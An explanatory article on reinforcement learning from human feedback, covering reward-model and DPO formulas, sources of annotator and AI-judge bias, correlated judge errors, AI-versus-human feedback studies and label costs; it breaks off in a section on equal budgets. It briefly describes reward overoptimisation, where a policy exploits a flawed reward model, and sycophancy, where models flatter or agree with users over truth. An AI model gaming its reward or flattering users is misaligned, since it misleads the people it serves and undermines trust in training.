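# Diversifying feedback in reinforcement learning from human feedback: effects on bias and cost

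## How does human feedback train a model, and where does bias enter?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that people recognise easily but struggle to write down as a rule, such as helpfulness, tone or harmlessness. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, released by OpenAI at the end of 2022, and is now one of several stages in turning a raw text predictor into an assistant. The training pushes the model toward whatever the judges prefer, so it picks up their mistakes and biases as well as their good judgment.

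Human judgments are also expensive. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the cost of collecting them well at hundreds of thousands of dollars, sometimes millions. Developers can diversify the feedback in three ways that may reduce the bias, the cost or both. They can mix in AI feedback, in which a language model replaces the human judge. This is cheaper, and the model's judgments have different faults from a person's. They can recruit a more varied annotator pool (the people whose judgments they collect), so that one group's views do not set the standard for everyone. Or they can re-evaluate the model repeatedly, collecting new judgments on its latest answers and retraining on them, which may catch errors that earlier rounds missed or created.

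### From two answers to a trained model

Developers start with a model that has already learned to predict text and train it on example answers until it reliably responds to questions instead of continuing them. The resulting supervised baseline (often called SFT, for supervised fine-tuning) is the starting point for later training and a fixed reference for measuring how much that training changes the model.

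The model then generates two answers to the same prompt, and an annotator picks the better one. Comparing answers is much easier than writing a good one from scratch, which is a large part of why the method works. Annotators often mark how strongly they prefer one answer, on a scale of five or eight points, but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce this to a record of which answer won, called a preference label. The label is relative, so the winning answer may still be wrong if the other was worse.

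Labels cover only the answers that someone has compared, whereas training needs a score for any answer at all. Developers therefore fit a reward model, usually a language model whose final layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single number. The standard link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(x, A) is the score of answer A to prompt x, then

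P(A beats B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Fitting means adjusting the reward model to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

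The last step trains the language model itself, which in this role has the name policy, to produce answers that score well. Chasing the score alone would be risky. The reward model is only an approximation, and hard enough training finds answers that score highly because the reward model is wrong about them. This is overoptimisation: the score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. Developers guard against it with a penalty for drifting away from the supervised baseline. Writing π for the policy and π₀ for the baseline, they look for the π that maximises

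average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The average runs over prompts x and the policy's own answers y. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] over those same answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers and grows as those probabilities diverge. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

This problem has an exact solution:

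π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The best policy's probability for each answer is the baseline's probability multiplied by the exponential of the reward divided by β, then rescaled by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. This is the best policy because dividing the objective by −β turns it into the divergence between π and this distribution, plus a term that does not depend on π, and a divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer, so in practice developers approach the solution by reinforcement learning. They sample answers, score them and adjust the policy in small steps toward the better ones.

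The exponential can turn a small bias in the labels into a large one in the policy. Take two answers of equal quality that the baseline produces equally often, one of them longer, and suppose that annotators pick the longer one 60% of the time. A reward model that fits these labels scores the longer answer higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β = 1, the best policy gives the longer answer 60% of the time, matching the labels. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.1, the odds of 1.5 to 1 rise to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, and the policy gives the longer answer 98% of the time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) similarly argues that when annotators' own condition while they work distorts their labels, the reward model absorbs the shift and optimising the policy can then amplify it.

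Many developers skip the reward model altogether. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO for short, that turns the solution above around. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward Z(x) term cancels. What remains is a formula for the probability of each label that contains nothing but the policy and the baseline, and developers can train the policy on the labels directly by minimising

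−log σ(β log[π(chosen|x)/π₀(chosen|x)] − β log[π(rejected|x)/π₀(rejected|x)]).

Each DPO training step widens the gap between the chosen and the rejected answer, measured against the baseline. According to Lambert, DPO performed slightly worse than full reinforcement learning in several comparisons, but it remains popular because it is much simpler. It doesn't protect against biased labels, because it still uses a reward, written in terms of the policy, and a 60–40 preference for long answers enters through the same formula as before.

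### Noise, bias and the choice of a target

Labels can be wrong because of random noise or systematic bias. An annotator might misread a sentence or give a different answer at another time, but this noise averages out as independent labels accumulate. More labels from the same source do not remove bias. In the example of the two equally good answers, 100 independent labels would give the annotators' rate of choosing the longer one to within about 5 percentage points (one standard error), and 10,000 labels would give it to within half a point. But the estimate would approach 60%, when the right figure for two equally good answers is 50%.

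Calling 50% the right figure assumes a standard, as does every claim of bias. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that annotators might play. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to settle. They may supply evidence about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may have authority of their own, as representatives of the public, to decide how a system should behave. These roles call for different pools of annotators. Designers who want to extend their own judgment should choose people who agree with them, so a pool that resembles the designers is not a defect in that case. A proportional sample of a community is the natural choice for evidence about its views. For evidence about harm, a wide range of backgrounds matters more than exact proportions, because outsiders often cannot foresee how something will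 hurt a given group.

Coyne uses two 2022 papers to show that projects differ on this point. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to their own preferences, and they screened annotators partly by agreement with the researchers' labels. Anthropic's team mostly let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement. Anyone who calls either pool biased has to say what standard they are comparing it to. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, treat choosing that standard as the central difficulty when annotators disagree. Before fitting a richer model, someone must decide whether the aim is an average preference, a subgroup's, an individual's, or a compromise that works reasonably well for all of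 them.

Random error and bias are not always easy to tell apart, so removing what looks like noise can also shift the results. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two RLHF datasets and found that annotators who contradicted themselves skewed the results in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Purely random error would have flipped some close votes, but it should not have moved the averages so far. The inconsistent annotators may also have held different views, in which case removing them changed whose opinions counted as well as how carefully people gave them.

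### Four places where bias enters

Bias can enter the pipeline through who judges, how they judge, how developers merge the judgments, and which model learns from them.

The most visible of these sources of bias is the choice of who judges. Annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, and Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring these differences can produce a policy that fits its intended users poorly. The labels behind the most popular models come largely from professional workforces. Lambert lists as open questions how diverse these workers are, how many people it takes to represent a population, and whether paid workers follow their instructions or their own values. An AI judge used in place of a person also has its own biases, such as favoring longer answers or whichever answer comes first.

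Even an ideal pool of annotators can make flawed judgments. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists well-documented human tendencies that could affect ratings, including favoring the first or last item seen, agreeing too readily, and avoiding risk. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, adds that annotators may prefer fluent wrong answers to less fluent correct ones, and that their standards may drift over time. It recommends fact-checking and expert labels for the first problem and periodic calibration tasks for the second. Sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them at the expense of truth, is harder to correct. Lambert traces it to annotator traits that developers usually don't think to cover in their instructions. Padding and heavy formatting have a similar origin but are easier to spot and correct. Even if annotators don't influence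 each other and their labels are statistically independent, those labels can share a bias when the same working conditions push many annotators in the same direction.

Designers also choose how to aggregate feedback, or merge several people's judgments into one training signal. Under majority rule, a six-to-four vote produces the same label as a ten-to-none vote. This is harmless if disagreement is noise around the designers' view, but misleading if the goal was to measure how opinion is divided. The Bradley–Terry formula also aggregates judgments, even without a vote, because it gives each answer a single score and so treats all annotators as sharing one set of preferences.

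Bias can also enter through the model that learns from the labels, and this source is the easiest to overlook. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models built on two families of language model, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, by finding which responses each scored highest and lowest across its whole vocabulary. The two families favoured different values, and the researchers traced the differences to the underlying models before any preference training. The differences appeared again when they trained their own reward models on different base models, holding the source and amount of preference data fixed. Perfectly balanced labels would therefore not guarantee a balanced reward model. The policy also inherits tendencies from the baseline. In the solution above, each answer's weight is multiplied by its baseline probability π₀, so an answer that the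 baseline almost never gives stays rare unless its reward is high enough to compensate.

### Why diversity helps only sometimes

The usual case for more judges is that their errors cancel. How far they cancel depends on whether the judges err together. Suppose that each of k judges scores an answer with an error of spread (standard deviation) s, and that the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The variance of their average collects k individual variances of s² and k(k − 1) covariances of ρs², all divided by k², which simplifies to

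s²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k].

The second term shrinks as the number of judges, k, increases, but the first does not depend on k. For s = 1, the values are as follows.

| Judges | Variance of the average, ρ = 0 | Variance of the average, ρ = 0.3 | Equivalent independent judges, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 3.3 |
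| No limit | 0 | 0.30 | 3.3 |

Ten judges reduce the variance to 0.37, but no number of judges can reduce it below 0.30. The last column comes from the formula k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ], which converts a correlated panel into the number of independent judges that would do as well. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) applies it to the biases of twelve evaluators with very similar training. If those biases have a correlation of 0.9, the twelve remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators would, although averaging cuts their individual noise to 0.29 of a single evaluator's. Such a panel is nearly as biased as one judge but looks far more reliable because its verdicts hardly fluctuate.

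Two studies of AI judges found error correlations above the assumed 0.3. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven families, all older than today's leading models, three sets of 1,000 language-inference questions and a set of 1,000 paired answers. Under standard prompts, the average correlation of their errors ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, so the nine were worth about two independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 configurations of AI judges to check product labels for online shops and measured a correlation of 0.36, so the 21 were worth about 2.6 independent votes.

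People did better in Kohli's data. Ten human labels per question were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which by the same formula implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. This comparison somewhat overstates how well people did, because the correct answer to each inference question was defined as the majority view of 100 human annotators. A mistake that most people share therefore did not count as a mistake.

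By the same formula, lowering the correlation ρ between judges can reduce the variance more than adding judges does. Going from ten judges to a hundred at ρ = 0.3 lowers the variance from 0.37 to 0.31. Keeping ten judges but choosing a more varied group, so that ρ falls to 0.1, lowers it to 0.19, which is lower than any number of judges could achieve at ρ = 0.3. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) shows that a group gains most over its individual members when their judgments are negatively correlated, so that one tends to be too high where another is too low. Choosing annotators who differ in age, country and profession may not lower ρ, because they can still fall for the same fluent wrong answer.

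All of this concerns errors that vary from one answer to the next. A constant bias has no variance, so it has to be calculated separately. Suppose the target is expert opinion, and two equally large groups of annotators rate some type of answer too high by 0.3 and too low by 0.1, respectively. Their average is too high by 0.1. A developer who had been relying on the first group alone would remove two thirds of the bias by adding the second. Adding the first group to the second would not reduce the bias, because the error would only change from −0.1 to +0.1. Giving the first group a quarter of the weight and the second three quarters would cancel the error exactly, but finding those weights requires knowing each group's error, and so having some expert judgments to compare against. If the target were instead the average view of a population made up half of each group, the equal mixture would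 have no bias.

If both groups rate the answer 0.2 too high, the average error is +0.2 however the groups are weighted. Adding a thousand annotators with the same bias would only reduce the noise around that figure. Changing the average error requires annotators who err in the other direction, or a check against the target, such as looking up whether the confident answer is true.

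## How reliable is AI feedback, and does using several AI judges help?

AI feedback began as a partial replacement for human labels. In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, which kept human labels for helpfulness but used a language model's labels for harmlessness. Lambert describes two stages, both guided by a "constitution", or list of written principles. First, the model answers a prompt, then repeatedly criticises its answer against a principle from the list and rewrites it. Developers fine-tune the model on the final versions. Next, a language model compares pairs of answers using some of the principles and picks the better one in each pair. These picks serve as preference labels, and training continues as in ordinary RLHF. People still set the standard for harmlessness, but by writing principles instead of judging thousands of answers. Training on AI feedback has been called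 RLAIF ever since.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), a Google paper, tests whether AI labels work as well as human ones, a comparison Anthropic did not make. It also explains in detail how to get a label from a language model.

### How a language model produces a preference label

The judge's prompt has up to four parts. It opens with instructions, which may only ask which answer is better or may be as long as a human annotator's guidelines. A few worked examples may follow. The prompt then gives the text and its two candidate answers, numbered 1 and 2, and ends with an unfinished line such as "Preferred Response=". A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, so the researchers took the probabilities of "1" and "2" and rescaled them to sum to one. For example, probabilities of 0.45 and 0.30 become a label of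 0.6 for the first answer and 0.4 for the second. The reward model learns to reproduce that split, which carries more information than a label that records only the preferred answer.

To add a reasoning step, the researchers first asked the judge to explain which answer was better, then called it again with the explanation in the prompt and read off the probabilities. With short instructions, this raised agreement with human labels on summaries from 76.1% to 77.5%. Worked examples lowered agreement on summaries and on helpful dialogue. The best prompt reached 78% on summaries, whereas people agree with each other on 73–77% of pairs from the same dataset. This doesn't show that the judge was as good as a person, because the researchers had kept only the summary pairs on which annotators were highly confident, and those are easier. On dialogue, which they did not filter this way, the best prompts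 reached 69% for helpfulness and 72% for harmlessness.

A judge may also favour an answer because of where it appears. When the two answers swapped places, PaLM 2 Large, the biggest judge, still chose the same position in 18% of pairs, nearly always the first. The smallest version did so in 56% of pairs, nearly always choosing the second. Lee and colleagues therefore ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the two results.

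In a simple model, the judge's log-odds for answer A are d + b when A comes first and d − b when it comes second, where d reflects merit and b is the position bias. The average of the two probabilities, σ(d + b) and σ(d − b), is above one half exactly when d is positive, so averaging picks the same winner as a judge with no position bias, but it weakens the label. With d = 0.5 and b = 2, the judge gives A 92% in first place and 18% in second, which averages to 55%, while an unbiased judge would give 62%. Swapping also doesn't correct a preference for long or heavily formatted answers, because an answer has the same length and formatting in either position.

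### The comparison with human feedback

Lee and colleagues trained small PaLM 2 policies for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies and giving harmless ones. For each task they trained one reward model on existing human labels and another on PaLM 2 Large's labels for the same kind of pairs of answers, then ran the same reinforcement learning with each. Human evaluators ranked the policies' answers for the first two tasks, but for the third they rated each answer separately as harmless or harmful, since many pairs were equally safe. Because the trained policies wrote longer answers than the supervised baseline, the researchers also estimated the results at equal length.

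| Human evaluation | AI feedback | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, win rate against the baseline | 71% | 73% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue, win rate against the baseline | 63% | 64% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless dialogue, harmless answers (baseline 64%) | 88% | 76% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 91% | 78% |

The differences between AI and human feedback were not statistically significant on summaries or helpful dialogue. In direct comparisons, the policy trained on AI feedback won 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue. Training on both kinds of label together brought no further gain. Adjusting for length matters more than the choice of judge, since it removes over half of each summary policy's lead over 50%. AI feedback did clearly better on harmlessness, but that measure doesn't account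 for usefulness, so an evasive answer can pass.

The two policies did equally well on helpfulness, even though the AI-trained reward model correctly predicted only 67.8% of held-out human labels on helpful dialogue, against 76.0% for the model trained on human labels. Many of the AI-trained model's extra errors evidently did not affect the direction of the policy's training, at least as far as evaluators could see.

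Evaluators may also prefer less correct answers. In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained a model at Tencent on labels from ChatGPT. People preferred its answers to those it gave before the training, but the share they found satisfactory fell by 4.58 percentage points, mainly because more answers were wrong. The test had only 240 prompts, so the fall amounts to 11 answers. The labels are firmer evidence of a problem, since they matched human verdicts on 78% of open questions but only 56% of maths problems and 48% of multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 50%. Giving the judge the standard answers raised the maths and multiple-choice figures to 80% and 82%, and training on the improved labels raised the number of satisfactory answers by 5 out of 240.

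AI labels have since become routine, and the judges are much stronger. Judges now commonly write out their reasoning before choosing. Since 2025, many developers have also had a language model write a rubric for each prompt, listing specific criteria that a judge uses to score the answers. Even so, Lambert concluded in November 2026 that nobody had fully established where AI feedback beats human feedback. Lambert advises newcomers to start with AI feedback, which costs a small fraction as much per label, but expects larger projects to add human data. Companies still treat their human data as a major technical advantage.

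### Current measurements of judge bias

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured biases with pairs of answers that an unbiased judge should call a tie. In one set, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. In another, both answers had the same content, but one was plain prose and the other used headings, bullet points and similar formatting. Each score below is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it chose the other.

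| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for the formatted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Average of the five | +0.18 | +0.53 |

The length scores come from 50 pairs, so the two slightly negative ones could be chance. The formatting scores are too large to be chance. Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so Soumik also ran a small check in which two people judged 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while every AI judge except GPT-4o chose it in 73–97% of the same pairs.

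People also favour longer answers, so when human preference is the target, the relevant figure is how much more the judge favours them. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which tested judges in five languages, found that they favoured longer answers by an average of 4.7 points more than human annotators did. The gap was 11.3 points for GPT-4o-mini, while two small models favoured length slightly less than people did.

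Findings on position bias seem to conflict. Soumik measured no more than 0.04 in any of the five judges and called the bias negligible. *PRIMEAPE* found that judges favoured the first answer in every language. In English, they chose the first answer in both orders in 18.9% of comparisons and the second in both orders in only 2.2%. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, reversed the order of answers in a set of deliberately tricky pairs, which changed 32% of the verdicts of a very small Qwen3 model and 12–15% of those of the much stronger MiniMax M2 models. The results probably differ because Soumik used two identical answers, which a judge can easily recognise and call a tie. The answers in preference data differ, often only slightly, and their order can still decide the verdict.

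Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers over other models' answers. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found it in judges that handle images as well as text, but in Soumik's results judges did not consistently prefer their own model family. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that attributing an answer to the judge itself or to another model also biases the verdict. Self-preference can affect RLHF less when both answers in a pair come from the policy, as they often do. It becomes a concern when developers pool answers from several models, because the judge may then reward the policy for imitating the judge.

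Better prompting and stronger judges both improve reliability. Soumik combined reasoning, a fixed set of criteria and swapped orders. This raised agreement with human labels by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, to about 70% for both. Among the eight judges that Yang and colleagues tested, the more accurate ones tended to have fewer reversals (a correlation of −0.96). All the judges in these measurements are older or smaller than today's leading models, which may well do better.

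### Is human feedback noisy and AI feedback biased?

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisier but less biased than AI data. If this holds, an AI judge is the better source when a developer can collect only one or two labels per answer, and people are better once there are enough human labels to average out the noise.

An experiment by Yang and colleagues confirms the claim about AI noise. They asked one Qwen3 model the same question several times, with some randomness in its output, and the errors had a correlation of 0.94–0.97. The model gave nearly the same verdict each time, whether or not it was correct.

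*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests the claim about bias using estimates of the share of a group that would find an online comment toxic. For each of 120 comments, the researchers took ratings by about 54 women and 54 men from earlier work and collected about 15 from non-binary people. They treated the share of each group that rated a comment toxic as the right answer. Other people and language models then estimated that share without seeing the ratings. The researchers measured the expected squared error of these estimates, which is their variance plus the square of their bias.

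A single estimate from a GPT model had less error than a single human estimate for all three groups. The models' estimates varied much less, as Lambert's rule predicts, but they were also less biased, which the rule does not predict. People systematically underestimated how many members of the group would object. They did even worse when estimating the views of a group they did not belong to, especially when women estimated men's ratings. Human labels have low bias when annotators report their own views and those views are the target, but this advantage can disappear when annotators guess at other people's views.

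One model estimate was also about as accurate as the average of three to five ratings from members of the group. But if half of a group finds a comment toxic, the average of four yes-or-no ratings has a standard error of 25 percentage points, so a model can match that accuracy and still be far off. The average of ten or twenty members' ratings would be much more accurate than the model's estimate.

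The models did worse for some groups than for others. Amin and colleagues varied the target group using a second dataset, in which each conversation had more than 100 safety ratings. All 16 models they tested became less accurate as the group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women and then to college-educated Black or Latino women. Errors also tended to be larger for less common groups, such as Black raters, than for more common ones, such as white raters. For several models, however, error fell when the target narrowed from Generation Z to Generation Z men and then to those men with no more than a high-school education. How well the training data covers a group probably matters more than the size of the group.

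A model can also score well by learning roughly how toxic people in general find a comment, even if its estimates miss differences between groups. The researchers therefore checked whether estimates tracked how the difference between two groups varied across comments. For women and men, people and the best models did about equally well. For men and non-binary people, people's estimates for their own group had a correlation of 0.31 with the true differences, compared with only 0.05 to 0.08 for three of the language models. GPT-5.1 came close to the human figure, but only at low or moderate reasoning effort. With 15 raters per comment, the non-binary averages are uncertain by up to 13 points, which limits how well any estimator could do.

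Reasoning often made the estimates less accurate, although it had improved the labels in Lee and colleagues' experiments. Amin and colleagues found that models shifted from predicting a group's ratings to applying their own definition of toxicity. In one case, Qwen3 32B reasoned that a comment insulting all men did not target non-binary people, and predicted that 42% of them would call it toxic, when 89% did. Reasoning also lowered a smaller Qwen3 model's estimates, but those had been too high, so they became more accurate.

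Some of the low noise and high bias that Lambert's rule describes may come from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The researchers compared versions of the same models before and after that training, using the ratings from women. For Google's Gemma 3 12B, the variance fell from 0.033 to 0.001, while the average error rose from about 1 percentage point to 10. Mistral's Ministral 3 14B changed in the same way, with its average error rising from about 2 points to 9. The trained versions were still more accurate for a single estimate, but averaging more of their estimates would barely improve accuracy.

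Lambert's rule therefore holds up better for noise than for bias. Liu and colleagues describe AI feedback as replacing the probability that a person prefers an answer with the probability that a model does, and any gap between the two carries over into training. That gap varies with the question, the group and the model. Amin and colleagues measured it for toxicity and conversational safety but did not train a policy on the estimates. Their results are relevant to annotators who are there to provide evidence about a community. Even a perfect estimate of people's views does not replace asking them if they are there because they have a right to decide.

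### Does a panel of AI judges do better?

A panel of AI judges can gain little accuracy when its members make the same mistakes. Kohli's nine judges were worth only about two independent votes. On one set of language-inference questions, the majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On the other two sets, the best judge was more accurate than the majority, at 84.2% to 77.7% and 91.2% to 88.7%. Shared mistakes also made agreement weaker evidence than it seemed. When all nine judges gave the same answer on the first set, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together. More sophisticated voting rules recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even with access to the correct answers.

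The best single judge is a demanding comparison because it assumes the developer knows which judge is best. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on the first set, so the panel beat the average judge by 4.5 points. Kohli points out that an influential 2024 paper by Verga and colleagues, which favoured panels, also compared them with the average judge. A panel can therefore protect a developer who has no human labels for ranking the judges from picking a poor one. If the developer has enough labels, choosing the best judge usually works at least as well and costs less to run.

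Other tests also found that adding judgments helped little. When Yang and colleagues polled their smallest model three times instead of once, its accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.5%, and polling it five times raised accuracy to 48.2%. Panels drawn from different model families also fell short of what independent judges would achieve. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested panels of three or four judges on seven sets of graded answers, and the panel's median score never clearly beat its best member. The paper also examined 83 cases in which Jev, a judge of a different design, was confidently wrong according to the human labels. The median of three language models gave the same wrong answer in 82 of them. Some of those labels may be mistaken, but comparing Jev's answers with the panel's median would not have flagged those 82 cases.

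When Amin and colleagues averaged estimates from large models of different families, the error fell modestly but often stayed above that of the strongest single model. Mixing judges reduces bias when their biases point in opposite directions. In Soumik's data, the average length preference of the five judges is +0.18, compared with +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because two of the five did not favour length. All five favoured formatting, so their average preference for it is +0.53. GPT-4o alone was closer to zero than the five-judge average on both. A developer worried about a particular bias would do better to measure it in each judge than to assume a mixture will cancel it.

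### Asking for critiques and rewrites as well as preferences

Developers can also vary what they ask of a single judge. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse AI Feedback For Large Language Model Alignment*, combined three forms of feedback from GPT-3.5 to train Vicuna-7B, a small open model. For a critique, GPT-3.5 suggested improvements and Vicuna rewrote its own answer. For a refinement, GPT-3.5 did the rewriting. For a preference, GPT-3.5 chose between two of Vicuna's answers. The researchers turned the critiques and refinements into preference labels too, by treating each rewritten answer as better than the original without checking that it was.

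DAIF chooses the form of feedback for each prompt by how uncertain the model is about its own answer. It measures uncertainty by perplexity, which is low when the model gave high probability to the words it wrote. The researchers divided 30,000 prompts into three equal groups and collected critiques for the least uncertain, refinements for the middle group and preferences for the most uncertain. A pilot on 500 other prompts had suggested this assignment. A model can often use a critique to fix an answer that is nearly right, while on harder prompts its two attempts differ enough that a preference between them is informative.

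GPT-4 then scored the trained models' answers from 1 to 5, averaged over question answering, dialogue and summaries.

| Feedback used | Trained with a reward model | Trained with DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 3.83 | 3.78 |
| A random form for each prompt | 3.69 | 3.69 |
| All three forms for every prompt | 3.56 | 3.59 |
| DAIF, matched to uncertainty | 3.96 | 4.16 |

Mixing the forms at random did worse than using preferences alone, and collecting all three for every prompt did worse again, even though it supplied three times as many labels. The gain came from matching the form to the prompt. Six researchers confirmed it by comparing answers to 300 test prompts. With DPO, they favored DAIF in 51% of cases and preferences alone in 19%, and the rest were ties. With a reward model, the margin was smaller, at 34% to 18%.

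The evidence for this matching is weaker. Yu and colleagues chose it using scores from an open reward model called OpenAssist, then used the same model to show that it beat the other five ways of assigning the forms. The GPT-4 and human evaluations avoid that circularity but did not cover those five alternatives. None of the comparisons measured judge bias. Because GPT-3.5 supplied every critique, rewrite and preference, any bias it had toward long or polished answers could have influenced all three.

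## What does a fixed budget buy from people, from AI, or from a mixture?

Lee and colleagues compared equal numbers of AI and human labels. A developer with a fixed budget has to compare unequal numbers, because one human label may cost as much as a dozen AI labels, or more than a hundred. The extra AI labels are worth buying only if they keep improving the model.

### What a label costs

Lee and colleagues estimated the price of a human label and of an AI label for their summarisation task in September 2023. A person would read a post and two summaries, about 304 words. Google's labelling service charged roughly $0.11 per 50 words, so each human label would cost $0.67. For the AI label they used OpenAI's prices for GPT-4, although their own judge was PaLM 2. Each judgment took 830 input tokens at $0.03 per thousand and 61 output tokens at $0.06 per thousand. Judging every pair in both orders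 doubled the price to $0.057, which they round to $0.06.

More recent estimates show a much wider gap between the prices of human and AI labels. Lambert estimates that a human label in 2026 costs $1 or more, and sometimes over $10 per prompt, while a label from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than $0.01. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) uses $1.30 for a human example and one or two cents for a synthetic one, and the synthetic price covers writing the prompt and both answers as well as judging them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that filtered millions of public preference pairs to train reward models, is an exception. It estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per human label, and assumed $0.50 for a human label and $0.05 for an AI label in a sample budget.

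| Estimate | Human label | AI label | Human price as a multiple of AI price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, 2023 prices | $0.67 | $0.057 | 12 |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2*, sample budget | $0.50 | $0.05 | 10 |
| Lambert, 2026 | $1 to over $10 | under $0.01 | over 100 |
| Banerjee and colleagues, helpfulness | $1.30 | $0.0102 | 127 |
| Banerjee and colleagues, summarisation | $1.30 | $0.0194 | 67 |

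Banerjee and colleagues estimated the figure of $1.30 per example by dividing the $60,000 or more that Anthropic paid crowdworkers for a 2022 dataset of attempts to provoke harmful answers by the number of examples in it. Provoking harmful answers is a different job from choosing between two answers. The figure also covers only the crowdworkers' labour, not recruiting and training annotators, checking their work, or the higher rates that experts charge.

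Those omissions can be large. Lambert calls a contract of about $500,000 small. The vendor delivers data in weekly batches over about six weeks. The buyer spends the first weeks calibrating the instructions and usually discards more of the early batches than of the later ones. If a team threw away a fifth of its labels, a price of $1.30 would become $1.63 per usable label. Human labels also take time. The Skywork team had fewer than 20 annotators, who produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, so 10,000 labels would have taken them three to five weeks. Some annotators were project researchers who volunteered their time, so the team's estimate of $0.10 to $0.70 may be low.

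Wages vary by country and by expertise. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that crowdworkers were paid an estimated $7.02 to $9.09 an hour, at least 1.98 times the local average. At those rates, a five-minute comparison, the slowest kind in the Skywork project, costs $0.59 to $0.76 in wages. A specialist on $100 an hour would cost $8.33 for the same five minutes.

The AI prices also exclude the work of testing prompts and checking the judge against human labels, and the cost of training the judge. AI feedback can still be expensive in total when the judge has to score every answer that the policy produces during training, rather than label a fixed set once. *Features as Rewards* (2026) estimates the cost of having Gemini 2.5 Pro check answers with web searches at $35 per thousand. With 32,768 answers at each of 300 training steps, the searches alone would cost $344,064. The researchers' own reward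 system, which uses a model's internal features, cost about $3,800 in computing over the same number of steps.

Banerjee and colleagues' synthetic examples could have been much cheaper. At the prices the hosting company Groq listed in July 2026, writing the helpfulness conversations cost $15.56, while judging them cost $1,052.67. The judge voted 32 times on each pair, with the answers in random order, and 92% of its votes matched its majority. Two votes, one in each order, would have cut the price per example from about 1 cent to 0.08 cents. The other 30 votes probably added little. When Lee and colleagues sampled 16 explanations from their judge instead of one, its agreement with human labels fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how much randomness they allowed.

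### Spending the same amount on each source

Banerjee and colleagues compared what the same budget buys in human and synthetic preference data. They started with Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, all base models trained only to predict text. For each budget, they bought a set of preference pairs, fine-tuned each model on the chosen answers, and then trained it with DPO on the full pairs. They tested budgets of $100, $200, $300, $400 and $1,000 for each source, and also $13,000 for human data. For $100, they could buy 76 human examples or about 9,800 synthetic helpfulness examples.

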